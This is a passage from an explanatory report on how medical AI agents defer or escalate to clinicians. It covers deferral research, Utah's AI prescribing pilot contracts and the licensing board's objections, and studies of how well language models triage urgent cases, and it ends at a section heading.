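Even a single doctor's accuracy varies over the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks how often the expert has recently been right and defers fewer cases to her when she seems to be tiring. It outperformed a standard system on chest X-rays, but the test used a simulated radiologist whose fatigue the researchers had deliberately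 exaggerated.

Mou and colleagues' system can check an expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends her. If it stops sending cases to a tired doctor, it can't tell when she has recovered, so they suggest sending her an occasional case to find out. They also warn that employers could use these accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

### CoDoC

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for hospitals that buy a diagnostic AI and can't retrain it. They described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2023.

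CoDoC's only input for each image is the diagnostic AI's confidence score. To tune it, developers need past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, and defers to the clinician wherever the clinician does better. In the simplest version, this produces two cutoffs, and the clinician reads every image with a score between them. Because cancers are rare, there may be only a handful at any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped most when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

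| Test | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms | Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 68.3%, against 67.6% | 96.9%, against 96.1% | 0.7 readings per case, down from 2.1 |
| US mammograms | One radiologist | 96.7% for both | 90.9%, against 84.5% | Down 53% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, most improved of five AIs | The AI alone | 89.2%, against 89.7% | 67.7%, against 62.7% | One reading per 3.8 cases |

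The headline result was a 25% reduction in false positives compared with UK double reading, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to a fifth. The UK test included 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer, so it is much stronger evidence than the US test, which had only about 30 cancers.

In the tuberculosis tests, CoDoC improved three of the five commercial AIs but not the two most accurate, which were already much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let the system use up to ten separate score ranges and learn from the test answers, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. It still gained almost nothing. A clinic could run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system.

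CoDoC adapted reasonably well to new people. It improved the sensitivity or specificity of every UK reader whose decisions were not in its training data. It also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was less accurate, although its inputs did not include their ages. But it did not outperform the human reader in that group.

These were simulations using old readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical". The radiologists had read ordinary mixtures of cases, but with CoDoC they would mainly see cases the AI had passed on, which could change how they read. Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies. The review *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (November 2026) still describes CoDoC by its original breast cancer and tuberculosis results.

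*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a similar system for grading liver scarring reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. But reading a scan is quite different from renewing a prescription. In the CoDoC tests, the image was complete before anyone decided who should read it. A renewal agent's information depends on the questions it has asked, and a doctor who takes over can ask better ones.

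### Handing over to another model

A model can also defer to another model. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) paired small language models trained on medical text with GPT-5-nano, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. One task was to decide whether a sentence described a harmful drug reaction, and the other was to classify treatment outcomes from hospital discharge summaries.

| Task | Small model alone | GPT-5-nano alone | Combined | Cases passed to GPT-5-nano |
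|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions | 94.8% correct | 83.4% | 95.8% | 7% |
| Treatment outcomes | 94.6% correct | 96.8% | 98.6% | 16.8% |

On drug reactions, GPT-5-nano was much less accurate overall than the small model but still helped, because it caught reactions that the small model missed. But the gain was only five sentences out of 500, and a plain cutoff on the small model's confidence achieved three of those five while handing off fewer cases. On treatment outcomes, the "correct" answers came from two larger language models. The researchers dropped the 16% of cases on which those models disagreed, which were probably among the hardest.

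Kondadadi and Ortega say that earlier work assumed the human expert was always better, but Madras and colleagues' melanoma example was about a doctor who was worse. Kondadadi and Ortega's own deferral model is closer to selective prediction, because it learns only when the small model is likely to be wrong, not whether GPT-5-nano would be right. It also doesn't escalate in the clinical sense, because there is still no clinician responsible for the decision after the handover to GPT-5-nano.

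### Outcomes nobody sees

To train a model to defer, developers need cases where they know both what the clinician decided and what the right decision was. Clinicians' decisions are expensive to collect, but developers can partly make up for missing ones. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, human answers were available for only 5,000 of 55,000 training pictures. They trained a model to predict when people would be wrong and used its predictions for the rest. The combined system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a method based on separate confidence scores.

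The right decision is harder to establish. If a clinic treats the reviewing physician's opinion as the correct answer, her measured error *h* is zero by definition, and the rule *C*(*m* − *h*) > *c* becomes Chow's rule, *Cm* > *c*. A pilot that records only whether physicians agree with an agent can therefore show where the two differ, but not where the physician would do better. To learn that, the clinic has to have someone else judge both of them or find out what happened to the patients.

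A clinic can only observe the outcome of the treatment each patient received. If a doctor stops a patient's lisinopril, nobody will know what would have happened if the doctor had renewed it. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) sets out when past records can still support treatment recommendations. One requirement is that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

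Suppose 1,000 patients on lisinopril have identical records, all mentioning occasional faintness. The doctor renews the drug for 800 of them. She stops it for the other 200 because they look frail, but doesn't write down the reason. The drug harms 8 of the 800, which suggests that renewing has a 1% risk. But if it would also have harmed 40 of the frail patients, an agent that renewed for everyone would harm 48 people, or 4.8%. With the costs used above, the agent should act at a 1% risk but defer at the true risk of 4.8%, since the doctor's error rate is only 0.8% (assuming that stopping the drug harmed nobody).

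More records would not help, because ten times as many patients would give the same wrong answer with more apparent certainty. Nor can anyone tell from the records that frailty is missing. Gutman and colleagues recommend calculating how much the estimated benefit would change if there were a hidden factor of a given strength. Their framework gives no recommendation when the plausible range of effects includes both benefit and harm. Assigning treatments at random would remove the bias, but few doctors would agree to renew a blood pressure drug at random for patients who look frail and feel faint.

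### Competence by category or by case

A written protocol uses patient categories to determine who is competent to handle a case, as the English patient group direction (PGD) for nitrofurantoin does with its upper age limit. A system that learns to defer could, at least in principle, use each patient's actual risk instead, and avoid sending a healthy woman of 65 to the doctor unnecessarily.

But under the PGD, she can read the age limit and object to it, perhaps by pointing out that Scotland doesn't have one. If an agent keeps a patient's case because it estimates that the doctor's chance of error is within two percentage points of its own, that patient would need both estimates and the records behind them to make a comparable objection. The doctor may also want to contest the decision, since it includes a judgement of her competence.

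The method could also change who gets to see a doctor. If doctors often misjudge a group of patients, the model will refer fewer of those patients to a doctor. Madras and colleagues consider this an advantage when the model is less biased than the doctor. It may well be, but a patient could reasonably object to losing access to a doctor because doctors have treated people like her badly.

Checking the model and the clinician separately would not be enough to find such problems. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive. The rate for African-American English was 23 percentage points higher with the model alone and 3 points higher with a simulated human. Combining the two using separate confidence scores widened the gap to 45 points.

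Deciding case by case also may not always be worth the loss of transparency. In Sun and colleagues' X-ray study, one version of the system received only the name of the condition in question, out of 14 possible conditions, without the image or the AI's answer. It was 97.5% accurate, as good as any version with more information. Its deferral policy would fit in a 14-line table that a hospital could print for radiologists to dispute.

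## What escalation rules have been written for AI prescribing?

Utah sets the escalation rules for its AI prescribing pilots in contracts with the companies. Under a mitigation agreement, the state suspends some licensing rules for a company testing AI, and the company accepts conditions in return. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The contract is therefore these agents' closest equivalent to the patient group direction (PGD) that an English pharmacist works under.

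### What the Doctronic agreement waives

Doctronic's escalation rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. Schedule A lists the rules the state will not enforce. Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal, which includes the escalation protocol. Schedule C is the formulary, the list of drugs the agent may renew.

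The escalation protocol has legal force. Under Utah's telehealth law, providers are expected to refer patients appropriately when needed, and the agreement treats the AI as meeting this duty if it follows the protocol. The state's promise not to take enforcement action also lasts only while the company keeps to the agreement's terms. So if the agent renews a drug for someone it should have escalated, the company's legal position depends partly on whether the protocol clearly required escalation.

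Under the agreement, the state also won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she doesn't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. She loses that protection if she takes over an escalated case and speaks to the patient. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this waiver. Patients keep the right to sue whether or not the physician is protected from discipline.

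### A renewal request, step by step

Schedule B puts each request through four checks:

| Check | What the agent does | What happens if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Has an outside service verify who the patient is | The agent says it can't help and gives an email address for technical support |
| Label | Reads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and matches the name to the patient | The same |
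| Pharmacy records | Searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription | The agent escalates to a provider licensed in Utah |
| Medical history | Asks about eight topics | The agent escalates if the case falls outside guidelines, is complex or raises safety concerns |

Patients who fail either of the first two checks are refused. This makes sense when someone presents another person's pill bottle, but the same rule applies to a woman whose bottle shows her former married name or whose label has rubbed off. She still needs her lisinopril, and technical support can't prescribe it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists a mismatch in the patient's identity or record as a trigger for prescribing agents to hand a case to a person. Doctronic's signed protocol requires this handoff for a pharmacy record mismatch but not for an identity mismatch.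 The woman can ask for a physician at any point, but she may not realise that this would help her more than emailing technical support.

The pharmacy-record check has the clearest escalation rule in the schedule. If the bottle is labeled 10 mg and a newer prescription is for 20 mg, the agent must escalate and doesn't have to judge which dose is right. The rule will miss some changes, because a doctor who tells a patient by telephone to stop a drug may not leave a newer prescription for the agent to find.

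The agent then takes the medical history. The eight topics are:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route;
2. the condition it treats;
3. whether it is working;
4. new side effects;
5. interactions with other drugs and supplements;
6. recent illness, changes in chronic conditions and monitoring tests;
7. allergies;
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

This is a sensible list, and probably more than many busy clinics ask before a routine renewal. But Schedule B doesn't specify which answers should stop one. For monitoring tests, for example, the agent has to ask whether the patient has completed them. A woman could truthfully answer that she had a kidney test last month without knowing that the result was abnormal. (Whether the agent should have access to her health record is a separate debate.)

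### Triggers without thresholds

A case can reach a physician in three ways: the agent escalates it automatically, the patient asks for a physician, or the pharmacist refers it back.

The agent must escalate automatically when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when it detects conflicting information, or when the patient's condition suggests a possible complication of the medication. The agreement doesn't give the thresholds, and it names only broad categories of red flags that the company's monitoring system is supposed to detect, such as dangerous drug interactions and signs of clinical deterioration.

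The hypothetical 61-year-old who feels faint when she stands up would probably meet the last condition, since lisinopril can cause faintness. The right response is less clear if she felt faint once, a month ago, after a hot bath, or if she can't name the new tablet for her knee. In the second case, her information is missing rather than conflicting, and Schedule B has no specific rule for missing answers. The agent might treat the case as complex, ask another question, or assume the tablet is harmless.

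The nitrofurantoin PGD has a long list of specific criteria plus a clause that calls for judgement, while Doctronic's protocol consists mostly of such clauses. When a language model is given the rule "escalate if the case is complex", most of what the rule means in practice depends on the company's instructions, its software or the model's own behaviour.

This makes the protocol hard to enforce. If Doctronic's agent renews a drug for a woman who felt faint once, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent broke the rule without knowing the threshold. The state's AI office must approve amendments to Schedule B in writing, but a threshold that doesn't appear there could apparently change without an amendment.

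There are some reasons to leave the details out. Specific rules for nearly 200 drugs would make the contract very long, and publishing every cut-off would help people tailor their answers to avoid escalation. The company may also have given more detail in its application, which the state treats as a protected record. Still, most of these reasons don't apply to a short public list of symptoms that always require a physician, such as chest pain, fainting or black stools.

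Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. This figure, the company's main evidence of accuracy, comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. The study compared diagnoses and treatment plans for new complaints and didn't test whether the system could identify patients whose prescriptions should not be renewed.

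### Patients, pharmacists and the calendar

Patients can ask for a physician at any point without giving a reason, and the interface has to present this option clearly. This is a good rule for someone who is worried, but an agent can't rely on it to find a patient who feels fine and doesn't know that her new painkiller is a problem.

Pharmacists can escalate any renewal to a Doctronic physician. The company must label AI-generated renewals and give pharmacists a direct way to raise concerns. This is the only one of the three routes that lets someone other than the patient catch the agent's mistake before the patient takes the drug. A pharmacist might, for example, spot a dangerous combination with another drug she has dispensed. But Schedule B doesn't require the company to send her the patient's answers, so she may have little more information than she would with any other prescription.

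The agreement also requires the patient to see a clinician, in person or by telehealth, after a certain number of renewals, whatever answers she gives. This mandatory referral can catch problems that neither the patient nor the agent has noticed. It partly addresses Stanford Law School's worry that automated renewals remove a reason to bring patients in. However, the agreement leaves the number to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug. A limit of four 90-day renewals would let a patient go much longer without seeing a clinician than a limit of one 30-day renewal.

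The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies to treat escalation as a sign that the tool is working correctly, and says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. The second claim is doubtful for Doctronic. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and the state says patients in any active pilot can request a free consultation with a physician. Doctronic normally charges $39 for a video visit. Unless someone else pays for the physician's time, the company would save money by escalating fewer patients, and the signed agreement has no payment terms to offset that saving.

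### The formulary

The agent may renew only drugs on the formulary, so a reviewer can check compliance by comparing its renewals with the list. The signed version has 192 entries in nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs and eye drops. Lisinopril, metformin and vitamin E are among the entries.

The pilot's ban on controlled substances rules out opioids, but its formulary includes nine anti-inflammatory painkillers besides aspirin, among them ibuprofen, celecoxib and ketorolac, as well as four muscle relaxants. Some reports wrongly list pain drugs among the exclusions. Including these painkillers matters for escalation because they can cause bleeding ulcers and harm the kidneys, and they are more dangerous alongside some other drugs on the list. For example, a patient could ask to renew both ibuprofen and the blood thinner apixaban. Both are on the formulary, so the agent's interaction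 check would have to catch the combination.

The list also includes drugs that don't fit the usual idea of a routine renewal. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, another law firm's summary, describes the pilot as serving patients with chronic conditions, as does the state. Yet the formulary includes a cough and cold mixture, the anti-nausea drug ondansetron, and phenazopyridine, which relieves the burning pain of a bladder infection and which patients normally take for a couple of days. A request for more of a drug like phenazopyridine is itself a red flag, because the patient may well have an infection that hasn't cleared.

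Each entry gives a drug's name, one or two conditions and a class, but usually not its form, its dose or a maximum duration. The patient's existing prescription supplies the dose, but the missing duration is a bigger problem. Doctors prescribe ketorolac tablets for no more than five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, but the agent's shortest renewal is 30 days. Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, and the list doesn't specify which form is allowed. A physician reviewing a request for a 30-day renewal of the tablets would almost certainly notice the problem, but the formulary alone wouldn't prevent the renewal.

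A list of drugs also doesn't show which patients can take them safely. The English PGD has more than thirty exclusions for a single antibiotic, while the Doctronic agreement has the same eight topics for all 192 entries and no exclusions tied to particular drugs. Renewal is easier because a clinician has already chosen the drug for the patient, but lisinopril, apixaban and ibuprofen can still be dangerous for different reasons. An escalation rule for lisinopril might include pregnancy, facial swelling and daily use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. A rule for apixaban would need to cover bleeding, falls and upcoming surgery.

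The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the state has since removed butalbital and flecainide, which would leave 190 entries. Butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, can cause dependence. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. The office gives no reasons, but both removals are easy to defend. Excluding a drug is simpler than writing an escalation rule for it when nearly every case would need a doctor's attention.

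### Legion Health's named triggers

The agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that combines clinicians with AI, covers a much narrower group of patients. The clinic's AI agent renews maintenance drugs such as SSRI antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the agent must escalate immediately if it detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that patients must be stable, have an existing treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist, and have had no psychiatric hospitalisation in the past year.

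| Element | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192 entries at signing, across nine classes | Non-controlled maintenance psychiatric drugs |
| Excluded drugs | Controlled substances and anything not on the formulary | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics |
| Excluded acts | New prescriptions and changes to treatment | New prescriptions and changes of dose |
| Eligible patients | Utah residents with a verified prescription | Stable patients under a psychiatrist's existing plan, with no psychiatric hospitalisation in the past year |
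| Identity or prescription not verified | Refusal, with an email address for technical support | Connection to a clinician |
| Automatic clinical triggers | Complexity above unstated thresholds, conflicting information, possible complications of the drug | Suicidality, mania, pregnancy, severe adverse effects |
| Patient's request | Physician review at any time | Human review at any time |
| Pharmacist's concern | Escalation to a company physician | Escalation to a company physician |

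The row on failed verification is based on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, which describes patients verifying their identity and prescription, answering some questions, and reaching a clinician quickly if anything doesn't check out. This rule is better than Doctronic's for anyone taking an antidepressant, because stopping some of these drugs suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms.

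Legion's triggers are much easier to use than Doctronic's. A reviewer can search the conversations for patients who mentioned pregnancy and check that the agent escalated every one. Since the state knows the right response, it could also test the agent with invented patients.

The other triggers still need definitions. An agent should count "I'd be fine with not waking up" as suicidality, but this isn't obvious, because the patient hasn't mentioned suicide. "Severe" could mean that a side effect is dangerous or only that it is hard to live with. Mania is harder still, because a patient in its early stages may feel wonderful. If the agent asks whether her antidepressant is working, she might say that she has never felt better, has started three businesses and hardly needs to sleep. To recognise this as a warning sign, the agent has to ask about sleep, spending and energy, and give those answers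 more weight than her satisfaction with the drug.

Excluding patients hospitalised within the past year removes many of those most likely to relapse, so the agent has fewer crises to detect during a chat. A hospitalisation is also easier to verify than whether a patient is "stable", which is a judgement. The one-year rule would not exclude someone who had become much worse at home without going to hospital. The state's general rule that prescribing agents hand over cases with signs of worsening should cover that patient, but it is as vague as Doctronic's triggers.

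TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported Legion's agreement in April. The agreement also sets numerical targets for how well the AI's decisions must match physicians' before the company can reduce physician review. Doctronic's agreement names the measures but gives no target values.

### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's agent can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription, so it can't rely on an earlier clinician's choice of drug. To compensate, the state allows it to prescribe only creams, gels and similar topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. According to the company's statements in ASCO AI in Oncology, the agent uses facial images and structured clinical data to select only from preapproved treatments.

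Nolla has the most specific published exclusions of the three companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists age under 18, severe or nodulocystic acne (the kind with deep, painful lumps), pregnancy, breastfeeding, known contraindications and organ impairment. Acne is too severe for the pilot if it scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, which usually runs from 0 for clear skin to 4 for severe acne. Anyone can check whether the agent obeyed the cut-off, but how well the cut-off protects patients depends on how accurately the agent scores a photograph. If bad lighting led the agent to give a 3 to a patient whose true score is 4, she would stay in the pilot.

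The state says the system "automatically blocks or escalates" these patients but doesn't specify which response applies to whom. For instance, a clinician could probably treat a pregnant woman, because doctors generally avoid tretinoin in pregnancy but consider azelaic acid acceptable. If the agent blocks her without escalating, she has to find that clinician herself.

Before Nolla can reduce physician review, it must show high agreement with physicians and zero missed hard stops. Missed hard stops are the most serious under-escalations. They are counted separately because a failure to escalate a pregnant patient's prescription could otherwise go unnoticed among hundreds of correct, easy prescriptions. This separate count is possible only because the state has listed the hard stops.

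The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla's parent company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also prohibits terms of service that disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, so the company can't use them to avoid liability for a missed escalation.

Two other companies have agreements, and their published escalation terms are mostly general:

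| Company | What the agent may do | Published escalation terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs on a broad formulary | General triggers, plus patient and pharmacist requests | Live since January 2026; initial term ran to October 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Named triggers and eligibility limits | 12-month agreement, reported in April 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe and refill topical acne drugs | Named exclusions and a severity cut-off | Prescribing by October 2026; due to end on 5 October 2027 |
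| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | The state's general triggers for prescribing pilots | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Assess women and design pelvic floor exercise plans | A general duty to hand over cases beyond its approved scope | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* confirms that Nolla's system is prescribing for some patients. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe the drugs. If the FDA regulated these agents as devices, it could require evidence for their escalation rules that the state contracts do not require.

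### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending suspension of the Doctronic pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They were concerned that the system would authorise refills without the clinical oversight patients needed, and they warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect the public.

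The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office argued that a physician was still reviewing every refill, so the program was already operating safely at the standard of care. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the company had adopted many of their suggested changes. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome, reminded the board that its role is advisory, and complained that a letter written outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of the state's open-meetings law.

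The reply is reasonable about the pilot as it stood in April. But the board was worried about what would happen when the agent began acting alone, and the argument from physician review no longer applies then. On escalation, the directors largely repeated the wording of the agreement, which requires the agent to escalate cases that fall outside guidelines, present clinical complexity or involve conflicting information. A board of practising doctors could reasonably have asked which guidelines the agreement meant and how complex a case had to be.

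The American College of Physicians shares the board's main objection, which is that approval happens without a physician's review at the time. Clearer triggers would not fully satisfy either group, because even a very good list misses some patients whom only a clinician would have noticed. Outside security testing also pointed to a risk of deliberate misuse, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

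The state offered the board a larger role, inviting members to review the pilot's data, including its escalation figures, and to comment on future proposals. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the office acknowledges that the board is well placed to identify thin oversight. The office has published two sets of changes to Doctronic's contract. One removed butalbital and flecainide, and the other requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group, rather than 250 overall, before that group can move to lighter review. Neither adds a threshold to the automatic escalation triggers.

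## Do language-model agents escalate when they should?

Doctronic's contract requires its agent to escalate complex cases but doesn't define complexity, so escalation depends heavily on how the underlying language model behaves. Researchers have tested models on invented patients and on health questions that people posted online. Current models usually recognise a textbook emergency when someone asks how urgent it is. They are much worse at recognising when they need more information, and at stopping a routine task when a warning sign appears partway through.

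### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 patient descriptions, and three physicians assigned each one a level of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Each description had 16 versions, with different details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had commented on the symptoms.

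ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). Those responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses.

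The prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. To find out how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (ChatGPT Health itself was not available in their region.) They varied the wording and the form of the answer, and got very different results on the four emergency descriptions:

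| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Here, requiring the models to answer with a letter made them look safer, but the same group found the opposite in another experiment with its own asthma case. Three models chose the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 forced answers, but recommended it in all 25 free-text answers. An early version of the paper argued that natural conversation improves triage, but the revised version withdraws that as a general claim.

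The free-text "errors" were also less serious than they sound. When asked about ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The language models that graded the answers scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, although the sample was small and deliberately included many hard cases.

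A follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, May 2026), compared the two formats in three small open models. Requiring the models to answer with a letter lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 17 percentage points but raised the other two models' accuracy by 10 and 7 points. The smallest model did much better when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which answer, so part of its problem was the layout of the options.

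A clinician who could not see the labels or the models' names then reviewed 16 of the free-text answers. Four made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to report, such as a blood pressure reading, and the clinician considered this appropriate in three. The clinician did not fully disagree with any of the 16 recommendations, but thought one hedged answer about asthma should have given the patient a definite instruction to get urgent care.

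The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies when given their basic descriptions. But some of the original findings still hold. No format got the six models to reliably send the asthma patient who had no test results to hospital, even though four doses from his inhaler had not helped. Doctors may disagree about him too, since he could still speak in full sentences. Comments from friends or family also made the chatbot change its advice more often in borderline cases (13% of responses, compared with 3%).

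In the most worrying result, which has little to do with multiple choice, a 27-year-old tells ChatGPT Health that he has thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of this case. When his message also included normal blood test results, the banner never appeared, although normal results don't show whether he is safe.

### Choosing a level and giving advice

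Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, compared the two kinds of answer on a much larger set of 914 cases, including real messages from an online medical forum. Twenty emergency physicians labelled 667 of the cases, with five physicians rating each one, and the rest kept their original labels. The study tested 12 models on the same four levels of urgency. These are the results for four of them on the 527 clearest cases:

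| Model | Under-triage, choosing a level | Under-triage, giving advice | Over-triage, choosing a level | Over-triage, giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 2.5% |

All 12 models under-triaged more often when they gave advice in their own words. Scoring may again explain some of this, because a language model sorted each piece of advice into one of four levels. That model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other, which was only 73% of the time.

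The distinction between a scoring error and a real one partly disappears when an agent can act. "Go to hospital if your glucose is high" may be good advice, but if the agent then closes the chat, it has left the escalation to the patient. A renewal agent also has to take a definite action on the prescription. It would be safer for the agent to choose an action from a fixed list before writing to the patient, so that the software never has to infer the decision from the message.

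Another 170 cases in AcuityBench fell on the boundary between two levels. On the remaining 217, the physicians' agreement was barely better than chance. Each model's answers to those 217 cases varied less across five runs than the answers did from one physician to another, so a model's consistency is weak evidence that a case is clear.

### Knowing what is missing

Models do fairly well when they only have to judge urgency from a complete description. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models were right 89% of the time on 50 invented cases, and mostly confused clinic visits with home care. (Half the cases were emergencies, so a program that always answered "emergency" would have scored 50%.)

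*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent systems on 453 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Physicians had classed each conversation as an emergency, a non-emergency, or a case where the need for emergency care depended on further facts. The systems sent at most 6 of the 134 non-emergencies to emergency care and recognised between 62% and 86% of the conditional cases. OpenAI's GPT Sol had the best overall score.

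The same models did much worse on CARE-Bench, which reveals a case in stages and requires a decision at each one. At 37 of the 135 decision points, the right action was to ask for more information:

| Model | Times it chose to ask, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 10 |
| GPT Luna | 4 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 3 |
| Jev | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 |

Jev and DeepSeek Flash both recognised 22 of the 26 urgent cases, so they could often spot danger in the facts they had. But they rarely treated a missing fact as a reason to wait. The researchers turned off or minimised the models' extended reasoning, which may have made them hastier than they would be in practice.

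Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether it had enough information helped it catch 36 of the 37 gaps. But it also reported a gap at 54 of the 98 points where the information was sufficient. With a stricter cutoff, it caught 26 gaps and raised 15 false alarms. A renewal agent could run a check like this before every order, although patients would still face some unnecessary questions.

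*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave models three choices: make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. It tested them on 50 synthetic cases, each shown with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence, for a total of 200 situations. Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed on which action to take in 137 of them. When given all the evidence, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%.

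Qwen's questions weren't clearly better than random ones. It made a correct diagnosis 44% of the time when given the fact it asked for and 38% of the time when given a random fact, a difference that could easily be chance. It was somewhat more willing to make a diagnosis after its own question, but those diagnoses were no more accurate. An agent may therefore become more confident after asking a question, even if the answer doesn't justify it.

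The option to ask also had drawbacks. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors but lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. Its overall error rate barely changed, so it must also have made at least a dozen new mistakes. Yang and Wu had labels only for the right diagnosis, not the right action, so some of the lost diagnoses may have been reasonable decisions that a cautious clinician might have made too.

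### Warnings in the middle of a task

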